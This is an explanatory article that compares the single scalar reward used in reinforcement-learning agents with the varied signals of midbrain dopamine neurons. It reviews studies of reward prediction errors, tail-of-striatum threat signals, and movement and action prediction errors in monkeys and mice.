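# Scalar reward in AI agents and the many signals carried by dopamine neurons

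## How a single reward signal trains a learner

In reinforcement learning, an animal or computer program learns by trial and error. It gets no instructions, only a measure of how well things are going. In the standard theory, that measure is a single number, the reward, which the learner receives at every moment, and training pushes the learner towards obtaining more of it. In the brain, a small population of midbrain cells releases the chemical messenger dopamine across much of the forebrain, the large front part of the brain. In the 1990s, theorists noticed that dopamine cells in monkeys fire in a pattern very close to the error signal inside a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

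That match suggested a simple account of motivation in which the brain reduces every good thing to one number, compares it with what it expected, and broadcasts the difference. Since about 2009, researchers have also described dopamine neurons that respond to threats, movement and novelty, and they disagree about how much of the simple account is correct. The disagreement is also relevant to artificial agents, most of which still learn from a single number.

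### Value and the temporal-difference error

A learner is always in some state, which is its present situation as far as it can tell. For a rat in a maze, the state is the sights and smells at one junction. The learner also receives a reward at each moment, written r, which might be 1 for a crumb of food, 0 for nothing and −1 for a shock. The designer sets these numbers in a program, but in an animal they depend partly on the body, so the same crumb counts for more when the animal is hungry.

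Reward alone is a poor guide. A rat may take a wrong turn and notice nothing amiss until it runs into a dead end many steps later, and it then has to work out which of its choices was to blame. The usual remedy is to learn the value of each state, which is the total reward the learner can expect from there onwards, with later reward counting for less. In the notation of Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, the article that did most to bring this mathematics to dopamine, the value at time t is

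V(t) = E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … ]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps ahead adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, to the present value.

A learner could wait until the end of every run through the maze, add up what it received, and correct its predictions then, but it would have to remember every step in the meantime. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, removes the wait. If the predictions are right, the value now must equal the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. Any gap between the two is an error, and the learner can compute it one step later:

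error = reward + γ × next value − present value

The learner then adds a fraction of the error to the current value. This fraction is called the learning rate. Suppose a state has a value of 0.5, the learner receives a reward of 1 there, and the episode ends, so the next value is 0. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value rises by 0.1 to 0.6. On the next visit, the same reward gives an error of 0.4 and the value rises to 0.68. With further visits, it approaches 1 in ever smaller steps.

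A light now comes on one step before that state, when the state's value is 0.6 and the light's value is still 0. Moving from the light to the state brings no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.54, which raises the light's value. Predictions spread backwards in this way from the reward to whatever reliably comes before it.

Many algorithms divide the learner into a critic, which predicts value, and an actor, which chooses actions. The same error trains both. If the rat turns left and reaches a junction with a higher value than expected, the error is positive, even if no food has appeared yet. The critic then raises its prediction for the place the rat came from, and the actor becomes more likely to turn left there again.

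A single error signal can train a system with thousands or millions of adjustable connections because each connection changes by the error multiplied by its own recent activity. The error is the same everywhere, but only the connections that were active just beforehand change much. Schultz and colleagues used a simulated creature in an arena of coloured blocks to illustrate how much this rule can achieve. The creature had three colour-sensitive units and so three adjustable weights. After it had met each kind of block several times, those weights gave it a usable map of which directions were worth moving in.

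### The match with dopamine neurons

The idea that prediction errors drive learning is older than temporal-difference learning. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered an effect in rats called blocking. Schultz and colleagues illustrate it with food. If a rat has already learned that a light means food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light and the sound both come before the food, so closeness in time alone cannot explain learning. The rat already expected the food, so it had nothing left to learn. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this principle into an equation, but their equation treats each trial as a single unit, with no time inside it. Temporal-difference learning extended the principle to the moments within a trial.

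Wolfram Schultz, a physiologist then at the University of Fribourg, had meanwhile spent years recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. The 1997 article reviewed those recordings and compared them with the temporal-difference error. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons gave a short burst just after the juice. The juice was unpredicted, so the error equaled the full reward. After several days, the cells fired when the light came on and no longer gave a burst at the juice. The temporal-difference error shifts in the same way. The learned prediction cancels the juice, while the light, which nothing predicts, raises the value from near zero and so produces a positive error before any reward arrives. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its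 resting rate at the moment the juice was due. The dip came more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus in between, so the cells must have had access to a prediction of when the juice would arrive as well as whether it would.

The match held for most dopamine neurons but not all. Schultz and colleagues (1997) report that 55 to 80% of the neurons showed each kind of response, and Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, treat that range as the share that behaved like an error signal. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) had reported a burst at the touch of hidden food in over 80% of neurons, and a burst that had moved to the opening of the food-box door in 77%. Depending on the response, between a fifth and nearly half of the neurons did something else,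 which the theory did not explain. The 1997 article also mentions that novel stimuli excited these neurons for the first few presentations, which is not obviously an error about reward.

The model also had unresolved problems with timing. When the experimenters delivered the juice half a second early or late, the neurons fired in response both times, as the model predicts. But their firing dipped at the usual moment only when the juice was late. The article counts this as agreement with the model. However, the equations alone also produce a dip when the juice is early, because the weights for the usual moment still predict juice that has already come. Some further step has to cancel that prediction. The model also assumes that every cue has a separate weight for each moment after its onset, an assumption Schultz and colleagues called underconstrained. In *Reconstructing dopamine's link to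 reward*, a feature in The Transmitter on the current debate, the neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri objects that no animal could track time this way for every cue that might one day matter. In the same feature, Luke Coddington, of the Janelia research campus, points out that reward responses in well-trained animals usually shrink but don't disappear.

The central finding has held up despite these objections, and other groups have repeated it in several species with several recording methods. There is also evidence that the signal causes learning rather than merely accompanying it. In a blocking experiment with rats, Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated the dopamine neurons. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they would normally have ignored, as expected if the burst replaces the missing surprise. When other experimenters briefly silenced the neurons, the animals learned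 as though a reward had been smaller than expected. Dudhabhate and Costa caution that the replications may partly reflect the choice of task, since simple tasks that a simple temporal-difference model can solve tend to yield signals that fit such a model, and the misfits appear when animals do something more complicated.

### Where dopamine goes, and the case for one broadcast

Most of the dopamine in the forebrain comes from two neighbouring groups of midbrain cells, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. Their main target is the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, includes the nucleus accumbens. *Increased vulnerability of nigral dopamine neurons after expansion of their axonal arborization* used tracing in mice to show that VTA axons end mostly in the ventral striatum and substantia nigra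 axons mostly in the upper part, the dorsal striatum. Recordings in the tail, the rearmost part of the striatum, show dopamine responses to threat instead of the usual responses to reward. The clearest reward prediction errors come from the VTA cells that project to the ventral striatum.

In the striatum, dopamine reaches the same tiny spines that receive input from the cortex. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (Long and Masmanidis, 2025) describes an experiment in which those spines grew only if dopamine arrived within two seconds after input of the cortical type. This roughly matches the learning rule, in which each change depends on both the error and recent local activity.

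One reason it seemed natural to interpret dopamine activity as a single broadcast signal is that choice seems to need a common scale. An animal choosing between a sip of water and a bite of food must somehow rank them. In *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions* (Lak, Stauffer and Schultz, 2014), monkeys chose between rewards that differed in amount, risk and type. Their choices were consistent, as if they placed every reward on one scale, and the error responses of single dopamine neurons followed that scale even when one reward was a liquid and the other a food.

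A single dopamine neuron connects to a very large number of cells in the striatum. Bolam and Pissadaki, in *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed*, count about 12,000 dopamine neurons in the rat's substantia nigra and estimate that each forms between 102,000 and 245,000 synapses in the striatum. *Emerging regenerative medicine and tissue engineering strategies for Parkinson's disease* estimates that one neuron reaches some 75,000 striatal neurons, about 2.7% of those on its side of the brain, and that each striatal neuron is influenced by 95 to 194 dopamine neurons. The spread must be wider still in humans. *Habitual behavior and dopamine cell vulnerability in Parkinson disease* gives 382,000 dopamine neurons for a striatum more than 300 times the volume of the rat's, or about ten times as much striatal tissue per dopamine neuron.

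Montague and colleagues concluded that the system could send only a scalar, because so many inputs converge on so few cells and each cell's output spreads so widely. Nearly twenty years later, Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, still wrote of "a global reward signal to striatum and frontal cortex". The inference is weaker than it looks, because the branching axon shows only that one neuron must send the same message to all 75,000 of its targets, not that all 12,000 neurons, each covering 2.7% of the territory, send the same message.

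The best evidence that dopamine neurons send a uniform signal comes from a comparison of individual cells in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error* (Eshel, Tian and colleagues, 2016). The researchers gave thirsty mice drops of water of different sizes and recorded from 40 confirmed dopamine neurons in the VTA. Some cells fired 15 times as strongly as others, but a single curve, multiplied by one scaling factor per cell, explained on average 84% of the variation in a neuron's responses to reward size. The cells that responded most to unexpected water were also the ones whose responses fell most when an odour announced it. A target could therefore receive the same signal from whichever dopamine cells reached it. The evidence is strong, but it covers only one part of the VTA, one kind of reward, and tasks in which the mouse had little to do except lick.

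### What the recording methods measure

Much of the later argument depends on which instrument a laboratory used. A spike recording uses a fine electrode to detect the electrical impulses of individual cells, to the millisecond. It covers few cells at a time, and it does not directly show whether a cell makes dopamine or where its axon goes. To identify dopamine neurons, Eshel and colleagues gave only those neurons a channel that opens in response to light, then flashed a light and saw which cells fired. Of 170 recorded neurons, 84 responded to reward like dopamine cells, and 40 of those also fired in response to the light.

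Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters a cell, as it does when the cell fires. Experimenters can use it to watch many cells at once, or only the axons that end in one patch of striatum, which shows where a signal is going. The glow measures firing indirectly and lags behind it. Dopamine sensors are also glowing proteins, but they sit on the surface of cells in the target region and brighten when dopamine binds to them. They measure the dopamine that arrives but don't show which neurons released it.

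These measures can disagree even when all of them are accurate. *Axonal Modulation of Striatal Dopamine Release by Local γ-Aminobutyric Acid (GABA) Signalling* describes how local signals in the striatum can change how much dopamine an axon releases, regardless of what the cell body is doing. Long and Masmanidis discuss a proposal that the impulses carry the learning signal while local release adds a separate signal for motivation.

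Optogenetics uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Because it changes neural activity instead of measuring it, Steinberg and colleagues could use it to test cause and effect. The method shows what a burst of dopamine can do, but it is less good at showing what dopamine ordinarily does, because an artificial burst across many cells at once may be unlike anything the brain produces.

### Four places where one number can become many

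A learner of the kind described above has four separate places where there may be a single number or a list: the reward, the value predictions, the error signals and the chooser of actions. Asking whether the brain uses one reward or several therefore raises four separate questions.

The reward can be a scalar, with food, water and pain already merged when it reaches the learner, or a vector that keeps an entry for each. Schultz and colleagues saw the difficulty with the scalar in 1997. A learner that gets one undifferentiated error, they warned, may learn to "approach food when it is actually thirsty". They thought that realistic behaviour would need a richer signal about the type of reward, and guessed that other brain structures supplied it. (Whether a list of goals can always be rewritten as one number is a mathematical question with a fairly precise answer, and it has its own section.)

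A learner with a single reward signal can still make several value predictions. For example, two critics might predict the same stream of food, one over the next few seconds and the other over several minutes. Dudhabhate and Costa report that several groups now explain puzzling dopamine data by proposing parallel value functions in different dopamine neurons.

Neurons can also divide the error signal among themselves. The error of 0.5 in the worked example above could be split between two neurons with errors of 0.3 and 0.2, each based on only part of the situation. A recording from either one would not look like the textbook error. The computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and his colleagues have proposed a model along these lines. Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues (2017) argue in *Model-based predictions for dopamine* that dopamine errors also reflect more dimensions of an expected outcome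 than its scalar value.

An agent can choose actions with one actor or with several that compete for control of the body. An animal can't run left and right at once, so it needs a way to resolve such conflicts. A rule such as "flee if the danger is above a certain level, otherwise eat" does this without adding danger and food together or putting them on the same scale.

A finding about one of these places does not settle the others. Lak and colleagues found errors on a common scale, but a brain could track food and water separately and combine them only on the way to the dopamine cells. A population of very different error signals, like the pair that add up to 0.5, can come from a single scalar reward. An actor that chooses by one final score might get that score by adding up the predictions of a dozen critics.

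A dopamine neuron that fires when a mouse meets something dangerous might reflect a separate component for danger in the reward, serve a critic that predicts only harm, or contribute a narrow share of one overall error. Recording from that neuron alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

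## Dopamine signals for threat

If a learner has only one reward number, pain has to count as negative reward. An unexpected puff of air in the face then produces a negative prediction error, and dopamine neurons should fire less. In recordings before 2009, some laboratories saw this dip and others saw a mixture of dips and bursts. Few had tested the same cells with reward, partly because the animals were anaesthetised.

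### Two kinds of dopamine neuron in monkeys

*Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals* (Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2009) tested the prediction in two awake monkeys. In one block of trials, coloured shapes on a screen signalled a 100%, 50% or 0% chance of apple juice. In the other block, they signalled the same chances of an air puff to the face. A few trials delivered juice or air with no warning. The monkeys licked more when juice was more likely and blinked more when air was more likely, so they had learned what the shapes meant.

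The researchers recorded 103 neurons. When the shape that always preceded air appeared, 24 neurons fired less, 38 fired more and 41 did not change significantly. The 24 behaved as the single-number theory requires, firing most for the shape that always preceded juice and least for the one that always preceded air. The 38 fired more as either juice or air became more likely, so they can't be encoding how good the situation is.

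When the air puff came without warning, 47 neurons fired less and only 11 fired more, so at least 27 of the 38 neurons excited by the warning did not fire more for the puff. Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggest that the animal needs to look and judge when warned, and to learn which action to avoid when the puff comes. They found that the neurons excited by the warning tended to lie in the upper, outer part of the substantia nigra. Those it inhibited lay lower and nearer the midline, some in the VTA, so the two groups probably send signals to different parts of the striatum.

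The next year, *Dopamine in motivational control* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010) turned this into a general scheme. As a later review, *Age-associated changes in the hippocampal-ventral striatum-ventral tegmental loop*, describes it, value-coding neurons support seeking and value learning, salience-coding neurons support orienting and general motivation, and an alerting signal primes both types to detect a potentially important cue quickly. Under this scheme, a burst of dopamine can occur without anything good or bad having happened.

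One detail of the 2009 method limits what it can say about threat in particular. Matsumoto and Hikosaka recognised dopamine neurons by their slow, irregular firing, their broad electrical spikes and a burst in response to unexpected juice. A cell that responded to danger and not to juice would have failed the last criterion. Their sample could therefore contain plenty of salience neurons but hardly any pure threat neurons, even if the monkey's brain has them. (They admit, too, that the line between their types was blurred, with a large group that fitted neither.)

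### What sets off the signal in the tail

The better candidate for a threat signal is dopamine activity in the tail of the mouse striatum. Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, found that the activity of dopamine axons there grew with the novelty and intensity of external events and did not encode the value of reward. Air puffs and loud tones activate these neurons, but a bitter taste does not, so the signal does not reflect unpleasantness in general.

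Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, mapped where in the striatum the threat signal begins. They placed a dopamine sensor at one site in each of 66 mice and gave every mouse tones at three volumes and water in three amounts. Water raised dopamine across much of the striatum. Louder tones lowered dopamine towards the front and raised it only in the tail, which they took to start 1.5 mm behind bregma, a landmark on the skull.

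The dopamine neurons that signal threat sit mostly in the pars lateralis, at the outer edge of the substantia nigra. They project to the tail of the striatum, but not to its other regions, the cortex or the amygdala, a structure long known for its part in fear. According to *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons*, the amygdala's central nucleus can increase their activity indirectly by suppressing local inhibitory cells. The tail receives input from the auditory and visual cortex, so a dopamine burst there could strengthen the connections that carry what the animal has just seen or heard, by the same rule that lets a reward signal train the ventral striatum.

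Furuyama, Ono and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison with the reward side in *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum*. They played bursts of noise, from 45 to 105 decibels, to mice with their heads fixed 5 cm from the speaker, so that loudness at the ear did not depend on the animal's movements. In the nucleus accumbens of 15 mice, dopamine fell during the bursts, and on average it fell further with louder noise. In six of the 15, the first burst also set off a brief rise, which looks more like salience. In the tail of seven mice, dopamine rose during the bursts, and louder noise produced a larger rise. The noise was clearly unpleasant, since eight other mice cut their time in one half of a box from 55.5% to 31.1% when it played there.

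So the same sound changed dopamine in opposite directions in two places. Furuyama and colleagues did not manipulate dopamine, so they can't show that either change caused avoidance. They also always played the quietest noise first, although habituation would have shrunk the responses to the later, louder noises rather than enlarged them. Their target in the tail was only 1.1 mm behind bregma, in front of the border that Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues drew.

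### What the signal trains

Menegas and colleagues killed the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum. The animals still avoided novel or intense stimuli at first, but their avoidance then weakened. If the neurons only triggered flight, the initial avoidance should have disappeared too. The researchers concluded that the signal reinforces avoidance, as a reward signal reinforces approach. In a choice task, animals also avoided the option paired with artificial activation of these neurons' axons, and the activation partly restored avoidance of an object that had become familiar.

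Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, studied fear learning in male mice. The mice heard a tone alone on the first day, received five pairings of the tone with a mild foot shock on the second, and heard the tone alone again on the third. The researchers measured learning by freezing, the stillness of a frightened mouse. In ten mice, they injected a toxin before training that destroyed the dopamine supply to the tail of the striatum. These mice froze less than 12 controls, both during training and the next day. When the researchers injected the toxin after training instead, eight treated mice froze as much as eight controls. The dopamine was therefore necessary for forming the fear memory but not for expressing it.

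The effect was also narrow. Treated mice learned normally to fear the chamber where they had been shocked and to associate a tone with reward. They were impaired in learning to fear either a tone or a light, so the deficit isn't specific to hearing.

To test the timing, Zafiri and colleagues used light to silence the dopamine axons only during the shock. The seven mice treated this way froze less than the six controls. They then paired the tone with a weak shock of 0.35 milliamps and excited the axons during the shock, and these 12 mice froze more than the eight controls. Exciting the axons without any shock did not create fear, which seems to conflict with the choice task of Menegas and colleagues. Zafiri and colleagues also cite another group's experiment, in which silencing the same axons during training spared the learning but impaired later recall, and they can't explain why its results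 differ from theirs. With groups of six to 12 animals, differences in where the light reached could plausibly account for the discrepancy.

### Threat against thirst

Real threats usually stand between an animal and something it wants. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues created this conflict with a moving object they call a monster. A thirsty mouse leaves a shelter to drink at the far end of an arena. When it crosses an invisible line, the monster, which never hurts the mouse, charges back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returns to the shelter.

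All 24 mice crossed the line on their first encounter, and most then fled without drinking. Over the first day they turned back progressively earlier, often before the monster moved. Over later sessions they collected more water. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, measured in 19 mice, rose when the monster charged and did not respond to water in sessions without the monster. In the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, measured in only three mice, dopamine responded to water but not to the monster's charge. Mice with larger tail responses avoided the monster more (a correlation of 0.69), and a big monster produced more dopamine and more avoidance than a small one.

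The manipulations are stronger evidence than the correlations. Six mice without dopamine in the tail of the striatum drank as much as six controls when no monster was present, so the loss had not made them thirstier or bolder in general. They got more water than the controls when the monster was there. Conversely, a drug that slows the removal of dopamine made six mice avoid a small monster that most control mice ignored.

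Downstream of the dopamine neurons, two intermingled populations of neurons in the tail of the striatum, called D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors, had opposite effects on avoidance. Mice without the D1 neurons avoided the monster less. Mice without the D2 neurons avoided it about as much as controls on the first day but never got better at reaching the water. Overcoming a threat therefore seems to require its own mechanism, in addition to the fading of a dopamine response.

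The toxin result does not fit well with the idea that tail dopamine works only by reinforcement, because the treated mice succeeded from the first monster trial, before they had an earlier encounter to learn from. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues also found that activating the dopamine axons immediately boosted D1 neurons and strengthened their later responses to novel stimuli. Dopamine could both push the animal back in the moment and teach it to stay away next time.

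### Does it behave like a prediction error?

Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019) reviewed their laboratory's work and described the tail neurons as sending prediction errors for external threats. They proposed at least two axes of dopamine-based learning, and Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018), in *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, had drawn the same picture in a commentary, with one axis for value and one for threat. In the terms of the learning rule, this means a second critic that predicts danger instead of reward:

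threat error = threat + γ × next predicted threat − present predicted threat

Suppose a shock counts as a threat of 1 and ends the trial. If the shock comes without warning, the error is 1. If a tone has led the animal to expect 0.8, the error is 0.2. If the tone comes without the shock, the error is −0.8.

The evidence for a smaller response to a predicted threat is good, though some of it has other explanations. The response to the monster fell over sessions, but Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues note that the mice may have learned either to predict the charge or that it was harmless. Habituation could also explain why the first burst of noise raised tail dopamine more than later ones. Zafiri and colleagues ran a better test of prediction by mixing shocks that followed the tone with shocks that came alone, in well-trained mice. Across nine recordings, the lone shocks produced the larger response,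 whereas habituation would have reduced the response to both. During training, the response also grew at the tone as it shrank at the shock, just as reward responses move from juice to light. When tones and shocks came at unrelated times, the response to the tone did not grow.

The omission test gave a different result. When Zafiri and colleagues randomly left out the shock on half the trials, dopamine in the tail did not dip. The monkey neurons that fired for unexpected air puffs did not respond to omissions either. In the mouse, an insensitive instrument probably doesn't explain the missing dip, because Furuyama and colleagues detected dips in the accumbens with a similar light-based method. The result also counts against a general surprise signal, which should have risen when the shock didn't come. The signal therefore looks something like the positive half of a threat error.

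A signal that carries only positive errors is a problem for the theory, because a critic that receives it can raise its prediction of danger but never lower it. The mice eventually learned to drink beside the monster, so something else must lower the prediction. One candidate is the dopamine that other midbrain neurons release when an expected shock does not arrive, and another is the D2 neurons in the tail. Neither experiment shows how such a correction would reach the prediction stored in the tail.

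The tail neurons barely respond to reward. Zafiri and colleagues saw small responses to unexpected reward, but a bigger reward did not produce a bigger response. In the ventral part of the accumbens, by contrast, dopamine rises for both unpleasant events and rewards, according to *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning*. The tail neurons also differ in this way from the excited neurons that Matsumoto and Hikosaka found in monkeys, so the monkey result should not count as an early observation of the same signal. The separation from reward isn't perfect, since other work implicates the tail neurons in harder reward tasks that require telling sounds apart.

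### Would one signed number be enough?

An ordinary reward prediction error can explain avoidance, so avoidance alone is not evidence for a second reward. Suppose a warning tone has a value of −1 because a shock usually follows. If the mouse runs to a safe place with a value of 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1, which is positive and reinforces running. Dopamine in the accumbens fits this account fairly well. In *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance*, Oleson and Cheer (2013) report that cues for unpleasant events suppress dopamine release there. In *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, Badarnee, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe release that peaks when an animal gets feedback that its avoidance has worked, and say that experimenters can improve or impair avoidance by changing this release. They interpret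 the release as a positive prediction error about safety.

A defender of the single number could go further and treat the tail signal as a copy of that same error with its sign flipped and negative values set to zero. The copy would rise for a shock, then shrink and move to the tone as the shock became expected. It would stay flat for a large reward and when a shock failed to arrive, because that is better than expected. It would also account for the opposite responses to noise in the accumbens and the tail. The lesions don't refute this explanation, since killing the neurons that carry the copy would impair avoidance but not drinking, as observed.

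If the tail signal were an inverted copy of the ordinary dopamine signal, it should rise in response to a bitter taste, which lowers value, but the tail neurons do not respond. Novelty doesn't fit well either, because it excites both the tail neurons and many ordinary dopamine neurons, whereas an inverted copy should move the other way. These two facts suggest that the tail signal starts from different inputs. Intensity, size and newness count, and an event can count without causing harm, as the painless monster shows. In that sense the threat system does seem to have its own reward function, meaning its own rule for how much each event counts. Recording the tail neurons when an expected drop of water fails to arrive would be a sharper test, because an inverted copy should rise and a threat error should not.

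A separate rule for threat doesn't settle whether the animal has one goal or two. A designer could define the mouse's total reward as water minus a weighted threat term, and let the tail of the striatum handle that term. Destroying the tail's dopamine input would then act like setting the weight to zero, and the drug that slows dopamine removal would act like raising it. But two actors competing for control of the body would produce much the same choices.

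One observation in the monster experiment might have distinguished between these accounts. Mice that had learned to fetch the water still ran home just as fast after the monster charged, so they seem not to have learned by revising a single estimate of how bad the far end of the arena was. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues infer that the mice overcame the threat without forgetting it. But mice without tail dopamine ran home just as quickly, so the fast retreat must depend on some other circuit, and its persistence is little evidence of what the tail has stored.

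## Dopamine signals for movement and action

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and makes it hard for people to start moving. A signal that only taught the brain which actions lead to reward would not obviously explain this, because someone who has walked for sixty years has little left to learn about walking. Yet for a long time, most recordings showed dopamine neurons responding to unexpected reward, with little activity related to movement.

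### Dopamine axons that follow running

Howe and Dombeck (2016), in *Rapid signalling in distinct dopaminergic axons during locomotion and reward*, imaged calcium in dopamine axons in the dorsal striatum while mice ran on a treadmill. They saw frequent bursts during running, most shorter than a second. The axons that carried these bursts were largely distinct from those that responded to unexpected reward. Stimulating such axons with light could make resting mice start to run, although Long and Masmanidis point out that the size and timing of this effect varied a lot between sessions.

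*Coordination of rapid cholinergic and dopaminergic signaling in striatum during spontaneous movement* describes recordings from eight mice that had never received a reward on the treadmill. Their dopamine axons were still more active during movement than at rest, which makes it less likely that the activity reflected anticipation of a reward. According to a review by Long and Masmanidis, da Silva and colleagues (2018) found that brief dopamine activity influenced how vigorously a mouse began a movement but did not affect movement already under way.

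Dopamine signals for movement tend to appear in the dorsal striatum and signals for reward in the ventral striatum, but the division is not strict. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* reports that dopamine axons in all three striatal regions it covers showed the basic features of a reward prediction error when mice chose between a larger and a smaller drop of water. So for several years, laboratories recording in much the same places disagreed about what the dopamine neurons there did.

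### Three genetic types

Azcorra, Gaertner and colleagues (2023), in *Unique functional responses differentially map onto genetic subtypes of dopamine neurons*, proposed that these laboratories had been recording different mixtures of cells. They sorted the dopamine neurons of the substantia nigra by gene expression into types named after marker genes, and put the calcium indicator into one type at a time. The mice ran on a treadmill and occasionally received an unexpected drop of water or puff of air to the face.

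| Marker gene | During running | Unexpected water | Air puff | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calb1 | Active when the mouse slows down | Strong response, larger for a bigger drop | Response smaller than to water | Medial striatum |
| Vglut2 | Active when the mouse slows down, with a longer delay | Response, but no larger for a bigger drop | Response larger than to water | Posterior striatum |
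| Anxa1 | Active when the mouse speeds up | No detectable response | Activity falls | Dorsolateral striatum |

The differences held even where axons of the Calb1 and Anxa1 types overlapped, so they depend on cell type and not just on location. The researchers then gave 43 recordings to a clustering algorithm that had no access to the genetic labels. It sorted 39 of them (91%) into the right type, compared with a third expected by chance.

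Only the Calb1 type behaved like the textbook reward signal. The Anxa1 type contradicts the common assumption that every dopamine neuron responds to reward. Fewer than 10% of the Anxa1 recordings showed a small rise after water, and Azcorra and colleagues suspect that this came from a few cells of other types caught by their labelling. Each recording averaged the signals from axons in a ball of tissue about 0.3 mm across, so individual cells could vary more than the averages suggest.

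Sorting neurons by type also settled part of an argument about whether axons release dopamine independently of the cell body. When Azcorra and colleagues recorded from unsorted neurons, the average correlation between activity in the midbrain and in the striatum was only 0.37, but within a single type it was between 0.58 and 0.67. At least some of the earlier mismatch probably arose because the recorded cell bodies and axons belonged to different neurons.

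None of this shows whether a movement signal drives the movement as it happens or changes what the animal does next time. Long and Masmanidis favour learning as dopamine's main role, and note that artificial stimulation tends to affect movement on only some trials.

### Learning to repeat yourself

Theories of habit offer something for a movement signal to teach. Animals tend to repeat what they did before in the same situation, whether or not it paid. A learner can acquire this tendency by keeping, for each situation, a prediction of which action it will take, and correcting the prediction after every choice:

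action prediction error = action taken − predicted action

The action the learner took counts as 1 and every other action as 0. Each prediction changes by the learning rate times its error, so the prediction for the chosen action moves towards 1 and the others towards 0.

Suppose a mouse hears a low tone and its prediction for turning left is 0.5. It turns left, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction for left rises to 0.55 and the prediction for right falls to 0.45. The next left turn produces an error of 0.45. After 20 left turns in a row, the prediction is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.94, and the error has shrunk to 0.06. If a sound the learner has no history with now comes before the same left turn, the prediction and the error are both 0.5 again.

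This calculation does not include reward, so the learner would form the same habit even if the water port on the left were always dry. The error also differs from a plain movement signal, which would be as large on the thousandth turn as on the first.

### The sound task

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this error in the tail of the mouse striatum, where other laboratories had found threat signals. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard half a second of short overlapping tones, mostly low or mostly high. The pitch determined whether the left or the right port would give water. The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the tail of the striatum in ten mice and in the ventral striatum in seven.

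Ventral dopamine rose when the mouse received water and dipped when none came. In the tail of the striatum, the largest response came when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This response persisted when the researchers left out the sound, and it grew with the angle of the turn when the mice wandered in an open arena. The test without sound matters because a one-sided response could reflect a stimulus, a movement or both. *Dopamine axons in dorsal striatum encode contralateral visual stimuli and choices* reports that axons in another part of the striatum respond to particular combinations of what the animal sees on one side and what it does. Sounds played on their own, at 60 to 80 decibels, produced no significant response in the tail. Furuyama and colleagues did see a response to noise there, but their loudest bursts were far louder.

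A statistical model with three task events (the sound, the turn and the outcome) explained 31.3% of the variation in the ventral dopamine signal over a whole session, but only 5.5% in the tail. Greenstreet and colleagues warn that this may understate the fit, since mice set their own pace and a session contains long stretches with no task events. Even so, the task left much of the tail signal unexplained. The claim that the tail signal does not respond to reward also depends on which mice the team included. They excluded eight mice with fibres aimed at the tail because their recordings showed reward responses. They checked the fibres in six of the eight and found all six outside the tail, which supports the exclusion, but they did not report a check of the other two.

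Several results separate the signal from plain movement:

- Over training, the turning response in the tail shrank while the ventral response to the sound grew. Changes in speed and turning angle did not account for the decline.
- The tail response was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial.
- Partway through a session, the experimenters swapped the sound for one side for white noise. The mice now made a familiar turn after an unfamiliar sound, and in six mice the tail response to the turn went up. In the ventral striatum the response to the new sound was smaller than to the old one, as it should be for a sound that does not yet predict water.

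The tail response was also insensitive to value. The researchers occasionally gave three times the usual water or none, and in other sessions they made one port permanently more rewarding. Both changes altered ventral dopamine as a reward prediction error would, but neither significantly altered the tail response. Of the models they compared, including ones for novelty and salience, only the action prediction error consistently fitted the tail response.

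### What the tail signal teaches

To test whether the signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain while the mouse was at the central port and the sound pointed to the opposite side. Over a session, the mice came to favour the side opposite the stimulation. They showed no immediate bias on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine was not just making them move to that side. In an open arena, the same kind of stimulation neither started movements nor changed them.

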